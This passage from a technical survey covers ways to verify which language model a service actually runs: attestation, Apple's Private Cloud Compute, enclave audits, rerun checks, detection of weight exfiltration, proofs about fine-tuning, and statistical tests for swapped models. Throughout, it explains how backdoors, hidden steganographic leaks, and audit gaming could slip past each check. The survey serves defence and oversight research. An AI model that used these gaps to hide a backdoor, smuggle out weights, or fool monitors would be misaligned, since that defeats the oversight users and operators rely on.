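At least one commercial service, Tinfoil, already takes a similar approach. It runs models inside protected virtual machines and fixes the SHA-256 hashes of the firmware, the virtual machine image and the model weights in each release.

The system prompt also needs to be measured. Bicakci's design is for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency wants to keep its scoring rubric secret so that applicants cannot tailor proposals to it, but a rejected applicant may want evidence that the agency applied the rubric it had adopted. The measurement therefore covers the weights, the rubric, the prompt template and the program that runs the model. The agency signs a list of the approved hashes and puts it in a transparency log. An auditor can confirm that the measured hashes match the approved list without showing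 the applicant the rubric. Duddu and He similarly check a hidden system prompt against a published commitment.

This would supply the link that Grok's published prompts lacked between the text on GitHub and the text on the servers. If xAI had included the prompt in its attestations, an outside monitor requesting attestations every few minutes would have seen an unlisted value soon after 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, without anyone having to notice the strange answers about baseball. Many prompts contain details that change with each conversation, such as the date, so an operator would probably have to measure the template and the code that fills it in.

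Someone can hide a change in anything the measurement leaves out, such as a settings file or a small set of added weights. Imamura describes a Linux feature that can catch such changes. When the system opens a file covered by a set policy, the feature records the file's hash. It protects the record with a register that software can add to but not rewrite. If the policy covers model files, the added weights would appear as an unfamiliar line in the record, though someone still has to decide which files belong there.

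### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best-known deployed system is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024 for requests too demanding for the models on its phones and computers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets five requirements. The servers must use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards. Technical controls, not policy alone, must enforce the guarantees. Apple's staff must have no privileged access, even during an outage. An attacker must not be able to target one user's data without a broad attack on the system. Outside researchers must be able to verify these guarantees.

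The servers use Apple chips and run only code that Apple has signed. They have no remote shell, which administrators normally use to log in and type commands. Apple records the measurement of every release in an append-only log and publishes the software images so that researchers can inspect them. Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks each server's attestation against the log, then encrypts the request so that only servers running a listed release can read it.

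This is stronger than publishing a prompt on GitHub, because the refusal is automatic and happens on the user's own device. It also depends on Apple controlling both the phone and the server, which few other operators do. Someone using a chatbot in a browser normally runs whatever code the operator's website sends, so a dishonest operator could leave out the check. Apple writes the iPhone's checking software too, but it has published the source code, and researchers can examine the version on their own phones.

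Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers verify the log, download each release and run it on a Mac. Apple pays up to $1 million for the most serious remote attacks and up to $100,000 for making a server run unattested code, the category closest to a secret software swap.

Apple may take up to 90 days after logging a release to publish its image, so phones can rely on software that no outsider has yet examined. A researcher who later finds something wrong can prove that Apple released the software, but cannot retrieve data that phones have already sent. Apple publishes source code for selected parts, but outsiders can examine most of the software only in compiled form.

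The hardware is even harder to check from outside. Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution before sealing it, and says that an unaffiliated observer monitors the later checks in the data centre. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) records that Ernst & Young, an accounting firm, examined the controls over the system that prepares the servers for use. But Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note in *Mind the Gap* that Apple's process does not let independent third parties verify the hardware themselves.

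More important for hidden misuse, Apple's promises cover what happens to users' data but not how the model behaves. Apple protects the model files against alteration on the server, but the images it promises to publish contain the operating system, applications and other executables, and the research tools run demonstration models. If Apple trained a political slant into its production model and released it in the normal way, the servers would attest correctly and every iPhone would accept them.

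In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and a Google security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple devices will still trust only software that Apple has approved. Apple keeps its own append-only record of the Google hardware in use. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest or hacked chip maker could not defeat the check alone. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

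InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes a systems architect, Jonathan Sandhu, who asked what would happen if a government ordered Google to do something that Apple would have fought in court. The software risk seems manageable because Google cannot make an iPhone accept a release that Apple has not approved, but Google has physical possession of the machines.

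An external auditor validated the design of Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, for its initial release, and Google plans to add further attestation for outsiders. Until then, users depend on the auditor's opinion of the design, whereas an iPhone checks a server before using it.

### Showing that the model answering is the one audited

A hash match is more useful if somebody has tested the model it identifies. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) combine hash matching with testing by running the tests inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave. Their method is meant for the common situation in which a developer will not hand over its weights and an auditor will not reveal its test questions, because a developer who knew the questions could train the model to pass.

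The procedure starts with an optional preparation step, in which an enclave compresses the model by storing each weight with fewer bits, so that a large model can fit into an enclave with little memory. The enclave also publishes an attestation linking the hash of the compressed version to the hash of the original.

For the audit, the developer sends the encrypted model to a new enclave and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. Neither can read what the other sent. The enclave runs the test, produces a single overall result and publishes it in a transparency log, together with an attestation that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the test.

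When the model goes into service, another enclave downloads those attestations and includes them in its own. The developer loads the model, and the enclave hashes it and shuts down if the hash is not the audited one. A user encrypts a question *p* to the enclave and receives an answer *x* with a new attestation covering

Hash(*M*), *p*, *x*, *R*

where *M* is the model and *R* is its audit result. The user's software looks up the audit in the log and checks that the hashes agree. The user can also keep the attestation as evidence. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose operator could prove in court after an accident that the audited model had been driving.

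The design has six security goals. Anyone should be able to verify which model ran, which audit it went through and which model produced a given answer. The weights and the test questions should stay secret. The enclave's software and the relevant hashes should be public. Each session should start with empty memory, so that nothing from one user's questions reaches the next user.

Their prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to four bits per weight. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three existing tests: multiple-choice questions (MMLU), news summaries (XSum) and conversations that may provoke toxic replies (ToxicChat). They then repeated the tests on ordinary processors without an enclave, and on a GPU with the uncompressed model.

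| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Correct on MMLU | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost of the enclave at 21.7 times that of the GPU, but this figure matches their run without an enclave. The enclave run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU at their prices. Most of the cost came from using ordinary processors, which were about 100 times slower than the GPU. The enclave slowed the model by only about 10% compared with the same number of ordinary cores, but the price more than doubled, mainly because Amazon's enclaves required a larger rented machine.

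The prototype produces fewer than two tokens a second, which is slower than most people read and too slow for a chatbot. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on GPUs with built-in protection to cost perhaps five times as much as normal. Apple's move to protected NVIDIA GPUs a year later suggests that the hardware is no longer the main obstacle. The compressed model did about as badly on tests without the enclave, so the enclave does not explain the lower scores. Schnabl and colleagues attribute them to the compression and to a difference in how much text the model could take in at once.

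The design would catch the coding-assistant engineer if she replaced the model after its audit, because the hash would not match and the enclave would shut down. It would also catch the error if someone deployed the wrong version by mistake. It would probably miss her backdoor if she planted it before the audit, since a general set of 500 questions is unlikely to mention the bank.

Another weakness is that the preparation step lets a developer serve the full model based on an audit of the compressed one. This is reasonable for average scores, but compression changes the weights slightly, so a backdoor that works in one version might not work in the other.

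Users of the prototype also have to trust Amazon, which designs the hardware, signs the attestations and runs the data centres. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware and letting each user decide which attestation to believe. This would make a result harder to fake, but the secret weights and questions could leak from more places.

### Physical access

The main objection to relying on attestation is that researchers with physical access to servers have forged attestations on current chips. Chip makers reply that their products were never meant to withstand this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice responding to one such result, excludes physical attacks of this type from the company's threat model, the list of attackers a product is supposed to resist. SecurityWeek reports that AMD takes the same position.

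That is a reasonable position for someone renting machines from a large cloud company. If the engineer's employer rents its servers, neither she nor her managers can physically reach them. It is much less reassuring when the operator owns the building where the servers are kept. Imamura accepts that the formal guarantees do not depend on who hosts the machine, but still advises using a neutral host with no reason to cheat.

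An ordinary attestation contains no evidence of where a chip is located, so an operator could claim to use a well-guarded data centre while running the service on a machine in its own back room. Several proposals would let the customer check this claim. With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, the data centre's owner signs a certificate containing a unique identifier for every machine it manages, and the customer's software compares that identifier with the one in the attestation. AMD offers cloud companies a signing key that identifies them as the source of an attestation.

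*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) applies the idea to Intel, AMD and Arm designs, so that any organisation can vouch for its own machines. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds. Sakurai thinks it is unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for chip makers to fix the underlying problem in hardware.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a more thorough method, Data Center Execution Assurance, which ties the attestation to a second security component on the host machine. The data centre's owner issues the certificate for that component. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach compare the two approaches and find that Intel's is simpler but ignores the host's own software, which an attacker might control. Data Center Execution Assurance checks that software but is harder to install. They helped design it, so they are not neutral, but they acknowledge a problem that affects both methods. A dishonest data centre could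 certify a machine and then remove it from the building, and the machine would keep passing the check until the certificate expired or the owner updated its inventory.

All these methods assume that the data centre's owner is honest. *Proof of Cloud* argues that a cloud company would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain from a physical attack on a customer's machine. This is plausible when the AI operator is one of thousands of tenants. It is less plausible when an AI company runs models in its own data centres, because the company would be signing certificates about itself.

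### When the approved weights are harmful

Even a perfect attestation shows only which model is running and doesn't reveal the model's properties. Imamura traces this objection to a 2004 paper by Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble, who argued that customers care about a program's properties and not its exact bytes. Bicakci makes the same point about grant scoring, where a biased model applied consistently would pass every check, as would a badly written rubric.

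If the engineer swaps in her own model after the firm has approved another, a properly designed attestation will reveal the swap. But if she plants the backdoor earlier, in the version that goes to the release manager, the firm will approve that version and publish its hash. Every server will then correctly report that it is running the approved weights, and every customer's software will accept the report.

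Imamura proposes attaching test results to the hash, as Schnabl and colleagues do, but would cover many kinds of audit, and program code as well as weights. The working prototype so far only checks the syntax of Python scripts and scans them for security flaws. Under the proposal, developers could still run many audits and publish only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises customers to specify in advance which audits they require.

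Whoever keeps the list of approved hashes can make a new model acceptable everywhere by adding one line to it. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the agency that runs the model also keeps the list, and would prefer that a regulator, a standards body or a group of institutions keep it. The firm would then need an outsider's approval before its customers' software accepted a new version, but the outsider would still need a way to tell whether the weights were safe.

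## Re-running computations and proving how a model was fine-tuned

Customers can use attestation to confirm which model is running only if they trust the chip's maker. A checker who holds the declared weights does not need the chip, and can instead run the same input through those weights and compare the result with the operator's answer. This takes a lot of computation, and two honest runs of the same model often differ slightly, so the checker has to distinguish rounding errors from tampering. Cryptographic proofs address the harder problem of showing that an operator trained or ran a model in a declared way without revealing the weights.

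### Checking a random sample

A chatbot picks its words partly at random. A fixed procedure generates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the model's weights, the question and the seed can in principle reproduce the answer. The operator publishes a commitment to each answer and its seed. Later the checker picks some answers at random, the operator opens those commitments, and the checker recomputes those answers.

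The operator has to commit before it learns which answers the checker will pick. Otherwise it could redo only those answers with the approved model. The operator also should not choose the seeds, because it could try different ones until the approved model produced the wording it wanted.

Suppose the operator altered a fraction *f* of its answers, and that repeating an altered answer always exposes it. One random check misses with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance that *k* checks catch at least one altered answer is

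1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If the operator altered 1% of its answers, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one altered answer, because the probability that they all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. That chance is nearly the same whether the service gave ten thousand answers or a million.

The number of checks needed depends heavily on the fraction of answers that come from the wrong weights. Suppose the firm that sells the coding assistant sent only requests mentioning the bank to the engineer's backdoored model, and these were one request in 100,000. Three hundred checks would have a 0.3% chance of picking one, and the checker would need about 300,000 checks to reach 95%. If the firm used her model for every request, all the answers would come from the wrong weights, but most would look normal, so the checker would have to recognise a slightly different computation from its results.

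### Why honest reruns differ

GPUs store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A model's answer depends on billions of such sums. Their order varies with the type of GPU, the software, and the number of other requests the server is handling. These differences usually don't affect which token the model chooses next. But if two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding error can change the choice, and the rest of the answer may then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that ran one prompt through a large Qwen model 1,000 times. The runs produced 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always pick the most likely token, with no random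 sampling.

A checker who tolerates small rounding differences will also tolerate small amounts of tampering by a dishonest operator. One remedy is to remove the differences. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, have adopted calculations whose results do not depend on how many requests the server handles at once. It proposes a different method, in which the server generates text at normal speed, then checks the tokens against a repeatable calculation and redoes any that don't match.

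NVIDIA also does not specify exactly how its chips round numbers or in what order they add them. *Hawkeye* (2026) lists both among the reasons that an auditor's rerun can differ from an honest original. But Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, used software that imitates several types of NVIDIA GPU to reproduce their output exactly. This requires the checker to have detailed information about how the original run was set up, and the server to avoid certain operations whose order is unpredictable. Under those conditions, rounding errors become useful evidence, because a different program or chip would have produced different ones.

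### Measuring the difference

Operators use many kinds of hardware and software, so exact matching will often be unavailable. Karvonen and colleagues instead measure how much an answer differs from what the declared model would have produced. Their simpler method, Token-DiFR, uses only the text and the seed.

A language model gives every possible next token a score. A common way to choose among them is to add random noise, generated from the seed, to each score and take the highest total. For token *i* the total is

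*zᵢ* = *ℓᵢ* + *T* · *gᵢ*

where *ℓᵢ* is the model's score, *gᵢ* is the noise and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. The checker recomputes the totals and subtracts the total of the token that the operator returned from the highest one. The result is zero when the tokens match and tiny when rounding has reversed a near-tie. A different model will more often return a token that was well behind. The checker can process a finished answer in one pass, which is typically three to five times as fast as generating it.

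In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with the range found in honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, collecting about a million tokens for each set-up. They wanted to catch an operator who declares a model with 16-bit weights but saves money by serving one compressed to 4 bits. Within 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs, the test distinguished the two with an AUC above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

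Subtler changes took more text to detect. Detecting that the model's working memory had been compressed to 8 bits usually took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. For the 30-billion-weight model, the checker could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 when the honest runs came from two types of GPU, because this made the honest range too wide. Using the same hardware for both runs solved the problem, as did giving more weight to rare large gaps when combining the gaps.

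None of the deliberate errors in these tests was a covert fine-tune. The engineer's model would probably differ slightly from the approved model in ordinary answers, and by a large amount in the few places where it wrote a security hole and the approved model would have written safe code. Averaging over thousands of tokens could easily hide those few large differences. Karvonen and colleagues advise people looking for rare bugs to preserve extreme values, and the same advice would suit a search for backdoors.

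Their other method, Activation-DiFR, compares the model's internal activity. For each token, the operator multiplies a long list of internal values by a random matrix shared with the checker. This shortens the list while roughly preserving distances. The checker does the same with the values from its own run and measures the distance between the two short lists. The method detected 4-bit compression from only two tokens, because the internal values differ even when the chosen token is the same. It also required 25% to 75% less data than earlier methods of this type.

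But the operator has to modify its software to send the lists, and the lists show only that the declared model could have processed the text. A dishonest operator could write an answer by other means, run the declared model over it and send the correct values. Karvonen and colleagues reply that this operator saves nothing, because it still has to run the full model. That would deter someone trying to cut costs, but not someone planting a backdoor, who would accept the extra computation. Token-DiFR is the better check for that case, because it tests whether the declared model would have chosen those words.

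Customers can also use it immediately with models whose weights are public. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the need for a seed, and compare the service's answers with those from a trusted copy. Customers without the weights have to rely on weaker statistical tests.

### Detecting stolen weights in the answers

An intruder who controls a server can steal a model's weights by hiding them in its answers. Wherever several next tokens are plausible, the intruder picks one that encodes the bits to be sent, so the text still reads normally. Whoever receives the answer then decodes the bits. In this case the operator is the victim and has the weights and the sampling seeds, so it can regenerate the answers on a separate, trusted server and look for tokens that the seeds should not have produced.

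Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, calculated how much data an intruder could still send without being caught. For a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, the check left less than 0.5% of the original capacity. For their example of a one-terabyte model, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 0.01, but its list of contributions gives 0.01%, a hundred times lower. The difference matters for a service that produces billions of tokens.

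False alarms accumulate if the operator tests every answer indefinitely. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, applied Rinberg and colleagues' earlier classification of tokens and raised an alarm at the first token labelled dangerous. The alarm went off in nearly every honest stream of 250 answers and missed every stream from an intruder who did not know the seeds. However, Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine results over time.

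The replacement treats each answer as one yes-or-no event. The event occurs if the answer contains a wrong token at a point where the checker's two leading candidates were clearly apart, since rounding rarely explains a mistake there. A set of honest answers provides an upper estimate, *q*, of how often the event occurs by chance. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

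1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

where *A* is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The number *λ* works like the size of a bet, and the monitor sets it using earlier answers only. If the server is honest, the bets are fair at best, so the evidence does not grow on average. A theorem from 1939 then limits the chance that it ever reaches 200 to one in 200. With the same allowance for an unlucky set of honest answers, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. The full method averages seven such calculations, each with a different idea of "clearly apart".

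On all four models tested, the monitor caught every simulated stream from an intruder without the seeds, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An intruder who knows the seeds is harder to catch because they can limit their changes to near-ties, where honest mistakes also occur. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught such an intruder in every stream at 0.026 bits per token, typically after 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

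At that last rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 260 trillion tokens, so the check still protects the weights in practice. But stealing a 256-bit password key would take only about 8,400 tokens, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that small secrets could still leak.

The two models with the most misses are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some parts of the network for each token. In honest runs they had about three to four times as many mismatched tokens as the other two, possibly because a rounding error can change which parts the model uses, though four models are too few to establish the cause. The 1% limit holds only while the questions, model and software resemble those in the honest set, so an operator would have to recalibrate it after an update. A covert fine-tune would also produce mismatched tokens and might well trigger the same alarm, but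 the experiments covered only theft.

### Rebuilding compressed files

People who run a model on their own computer usually download a compressed version, often made by someone other than the developer. The developer's signature covers the original weights and does not match the compressed file. A signature from the person who compressed the weights shows who made the file, but not that it is a faithful compression of the original. The obvious check is to compress the signed weights again and compare the new file's hash with that of the downloaded one.

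In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined how often published information is enough to repeat a model's compression. They checked the 200 most-downloaded collections on Hugging Face of models in GGUF, a common format for compressed models, excluding two that contained no model file. None of the other 198 recorded everything needed. They usually lacked details of the build environment (the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings), for which GGUF has no field. By comparison, after years of work on the problem, independent rebuilds exactly reproduce over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux.

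Most of the problem behind the result of 0 out of 198 could be fixed by recording a few more settings. Liu and Tsai chose four collections with fuller descriptions and tried to rebuild two files from each. The published information alone reproduced none of the main 4-bit files. When they added an arithmetic setting of the compiler and, for some models, the number of bits used in each part, they reproduced seven of the eight files exactly on ordinary PC processors. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical files on every platform they tested and made the model only 0.06% worse at predicting text, but the compression program does not use it by default.

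A checker who does not rebuild the model exactly has to decide whether a difference is small enough to have arisen without tampering. Liu and Tsai estimate that someone could change up to about 0.2% of the weights, scattered at random, by one step each and stay within normal variation. That is 16 million changes in a model with eight billion weights, and the limit rises as the checker allows for more kinds of computer. Their statistical test also missed a targeted change to the part of the model that converts tokens into numbers. They therefore recommend exact rebuilding rather than relying on the test.

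An exact match shows only that the weights were compressed as claimed. Earlier research showed that an attacker can prepare weights that behave well at full precision and badly once compressed. Repeating the compression correctly on such weights would reproduce the harmful file exactly, so the file would pass the check.

### Proofs that keep the weights secret

All these checks require the original weights, which most commercial operators keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. For example, an operator might prove that the model behind a published commitment produced a certain answer while keeping the model hidden.

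The operator first turns the computation into a long list of equations, each connecting one step to the next, and commits to all the intermediate values. It then encodes the equations as polynomials, expressions such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1. Two different polynomials whose highest power is 8,000 can agree at no more than 8,000 values of *x*. If the checker picks *x* at random from about 2²⁵⁶ possibilities after the operator has committed, a false claim has almost no chance of passing. The checker can therefore test one point instead of every equation, and further cryptography hides everything except whether the test succeeded.

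Making such a proof takes an enormous amount of computing. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 44 minutes per token for a model with seven billion weights. Another system would need about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the computation spent on proofs by requiring them for only a few randomly chosen answers. The auditor sends requests that look like any other user's, and the operator doesn't learn that an answer needs a proof until after it has answered. The operator then proves how far the answer's scores lie from those of the declared model, because rounding would make it impractical to prove that every calculation was exact. The auditor looks for a pattern in these differences over many requests.

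### Proofs about fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a large model changes too many numbers to prove easily, so most of this work covers LoRA, the usual way of fine-tuning with a small set of new weights. LoRA leaves each large table of weights *W* alone and adds the product of two thin tables, *B* and *A*:

*W* + *BA*

The length of their shorter side is called the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, a rank of 8 means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

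In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) describe a proof that covers the whole training run. Before training, the operator publishes three values:

- a hash of the starting model
- a commitment to the training data, in the form of a Merkle tree whose entries also cover each example's source and licence
- a hash of the training plan, including the learning rate, the rank and the rules for choosing examples

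For each training step, the operator then proves that the examples came from the committed data, that it computed the weight updates as planned, and that the step started from the weights the previous step produced. The operator combines these proofs into a single proof for the whole run.

The checker learns that the final weights, identified by their hash, came from the committed data and plan, within a stated margin for rounding. The proof can also show that training stayed within quotas, such as a limit on medical examples. The data and intermediate calculations remain hidden. When Akgül and colleagues secretly changed the learning rate partway through training, the proof failed.

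Each step took 16.8 seconds to prove at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, on a server with two to four large GPUs. At rank 8, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take almost two days. The finished proof was about 4 megabytes, and a laptop could check it in a fifth of a second. The model became 2% to 3% worse at predicting text. These figures are hard to apply elsewhere because the description of the training set-up omits the base model's name and size. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes a similar proof, also for LoRA.

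*Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) proposes a proof that covers only the difference between the old and new weights, regardless of how the training was done. A regulator might permit an update only if it is small overall, has a low rank, or changes no more than a certain number of weights. The operator proves that its update meets the rule without revealing either model. For GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, generating the proof took about six minutes on one processor core. The proof was 1.7 megabytes and could be verified in about 10 milliseconds. The prototype only simulates one of its main cryptographic components, so a real version might take more or less time.

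The rank check rejected all 500 updates that had a rank of 16 instead of the permitted 8, and the check on the number of changed weights also rejected all 500 violations. The check on overall size is less convincing. It gives each weight change a random plus or minus sign, adds the changes up, repeats this 40 times, and rejects the update if any total is too large. Shang and colleagues report that it rejected 498 of 500 updates that were one and a half times the permitted size. But the paper's formula sets the limit for each total at about 4.4 times the permitted size. Updates one and a half times the permitted size should exceed that limit in only about one total in 300, so the check should reject only about one in eight of them. Either the experiment used a stricter limit or the reported result is wrong.

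### Auditing a fine-tune without seeing the model

Many companies pay an operator to fine-tune its secret model on their data but never receive the resulting model. *Trusting What You Cannot See*, by Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), presents AFTUNE, a system for these customers. AFTUNE returns to random sampling and needs no zero-knowledge proof.

The operator trains on ordinary GPUs. It divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps, and sends the customer hashes of each block's inputs and outputs. After training, the customer picks blocks at random, and a trusted execution environment on the operator's premises repeats them and reports whether the results match. The customer still has to trust a chip, as with attestation, but the protected hardware only has to hold one block at a time. Running the entire job inside it would be far too slow,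 since even a small image model took 31 times as long to train that way.

By the same sampling formula, if the operator tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking 10 of them has a 65% chance of finding at least one. The chance of detection depends heavily on how the operator cheated. For Llama 3.1 8B, checking 5% of the blocks had a 99.3% chance of detecting that the operator had skipped half the training. If the operator altered a fifth of the weights in a single step, checking 30% of the blocks had only a 51% chance of detecting it. A customer mainly worried about poisoned data can do better by checking only the blocks where the data enters. With 10% of the examples replaced, checking a tenth of those blocks had a 97.8% chance of detecting the replacement.

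The three ways of checking a fine-tune compare as follows.

| Method | What the checker must trust | Largest language model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the whole run (Akgül and colleagues) | The cryptography | Not named | 17 to 31 seconds per training step |
| Proof about the size or shape of the change (Shang and colleagues) | The cryptography, and whoever supplied the original model | 124 million weights | About 6 minutes |
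| Repeating random blocks (Jin and colleagues) | The chip maker, and luck unless every block is checked | 14 billion weights | 11% to 36% more training time; 21 to 122 seconds to check a block |

AFTUNE is the closest to practical use, but it needs a lot of storage. For Llama 3.1 8B, it stored 131 to 201 gigabytes of data for every 2,048 training examples.

Rounding errors also affect this method. Jin and colleagues found that planting a backdoor during training required changes far larger than rounding errors, so the two were easy to tell apart. But when they checked the model's answers the same way, rounding errors in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, were as large as some harmful changes. They recommend using at least 32-bit numbers for checking answers, which would make a busy service more expensive to run. They say an operator would rarely have time to work out a harmful change while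 a customer waits for a reply, but they do not treat this as a guarantee.

### What a valid proof can miss

A small change to a model can still be harmful. The coding-assistant engineer could train her backdoor as a rank-8 LoRA update, and a rule that permits rank-8 updates would accept it. Shang and colleagues say that their method limits how the weights change, not how the model behaves, and they recommend testing the model as well.

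The proof of a whole training run has the same weakness if she controls the training data. She could commit to a few thousand examples of vulnerable code, follow the declared plan exactly and obtain a valid proof. Quotas would not help, because they depend on how someone labelled the examples. The proof would expose her only if another person had approved the data first and she then added her own.

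Audits of the finished model can also mislead when the developer knows the test cases in advance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) gives the example of an insurer that wants to deny most claims but must prove to an auditor that its model is accurate. The auditor shows the insurer the test cases before the insurer commits to a model. The insurer adds those cases to its training data with the correct decisions, then surrounds each one with slightly altered copies marked "deny". A decision tree, a simple model that reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, trained on this data gets the test cases right and denies nearly everything else.

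The insurer then trains the model honestly on this data, so every proof about the training and the test is valid. In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new cases of the same kind. Comparing the training data with the audit data may not reveal this, because the insurer can add more copies of the audit cases until the two datasets are statistically similar. Some attacks worked even when the insurer knew only a small part of the test. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, although for some of these this depended on whether the audit used public data.

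They propose that the developer commit to the model first, and that the auditor then draw test cases the developer has never seen. The auditor should not reuse the cases once the developer has learned much about them. The enclave audits that Schnabl and colleagues designed can meet this condition, although their prototype used public tests.

Fresh questions would stop the insurer, whose model is wrong about most new cases. They would be much less effective against the engineer's backdoor, since few, if any, would mention the bank.

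## Testing a service from outside for a swapped model

Attestation, recomputation and cryptographic proof require things most customers never get, such as a special chip, the declared weights or a proof from the operator. An ordinary customer can only send prompts and read the answers, but still wants to know whether the declared model produced them. Researchers call it model substitution when an operator serves a different or altered model under the declared name.

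Resellers seem to swap models fairly often. Some researchers cannot buy direct access to models such as GPT-5 because of the price or where they live, so they use services that do not disclose where their answers come from. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. It tested eight models at each of three services, and 11 of the 24 resembled another model more than the advertised one. Two of the services sold a "GPT-5" that looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The resold Gemini 2.5 Flash did resemble Google's, but it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, against 84% for the official service. A low score shows that a service differs from the official one without identifying the difference.

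### Comparing two sets of answers

Because a chatbot's answers vary, one strange answer proves little. The customer has to compare distributions, meaning how often each possible answer occurs. Write *P* for the declared model's distribution and *Q* for the service's. The test starts from the null hypothesis that the operator is honest:

*P*(answer | prompt) = *Q*(answer | prompt) for every prompt

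The tester rejects this hypothesis only if the collected answers would be very unlikely under it. With the usual 5% threshold, the tester should accuse an honest operator at most one time in 20.

To measure the gap between *P* and *Q*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = E *k*(*x*, *x*′) + E *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2E *k*(*x*, *y*)

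Here *x* and *x*′ are two answers from the declared model to the same prompt, *y* and *y*′ are two answers from the service, *k* scores how similar two answers are, and E means the average. E *k*(*x*, *x*′) measures how similar the declared model's answers are to one another, E *k*(*y*, *y*′) measures the same for the service's answers, and E *k*(*x*, *y*) measures how similar the declared model's answers are to the service's. If the same model wrote all the answers, the three averages are equal and the total is zero.

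Suppose the declared model answers a question "yes" 80% of the time and the service answers "yes" 60% of the time, with all other answers "no". Let *k* be 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. Two answers from the declared model match with probability 0.68, two from the service with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.56. MMD² is then 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56, or 0.08.

Real samples never give exactly zero, so the tester needs to know how large a value chance could produce. One way to find out is to pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the value, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the real one, the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

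For longer answers, Gao and colleagues let *k* count the positions at which two answers have the same token. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, their test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked models. It also detected a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This suggests that training on one subject also changes a model's answers on others. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 commercial Llama services, at less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights.

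Counting matches position by position can miss a difference between two models. If one answers "red car" or "blue bus" equally often, and the other answers "red bus" or "blue car" equally often, each word is equally common in each position and the MMD is zero. Requiring whole answers to match exactly would fix this, but two long answers are almost never identical. Exact matching is practical when there are few possible answers. *AgentProv* (2026) applies it to an agent's choice among a short list of tools, where the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

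### Ranking each answer against the declared weights

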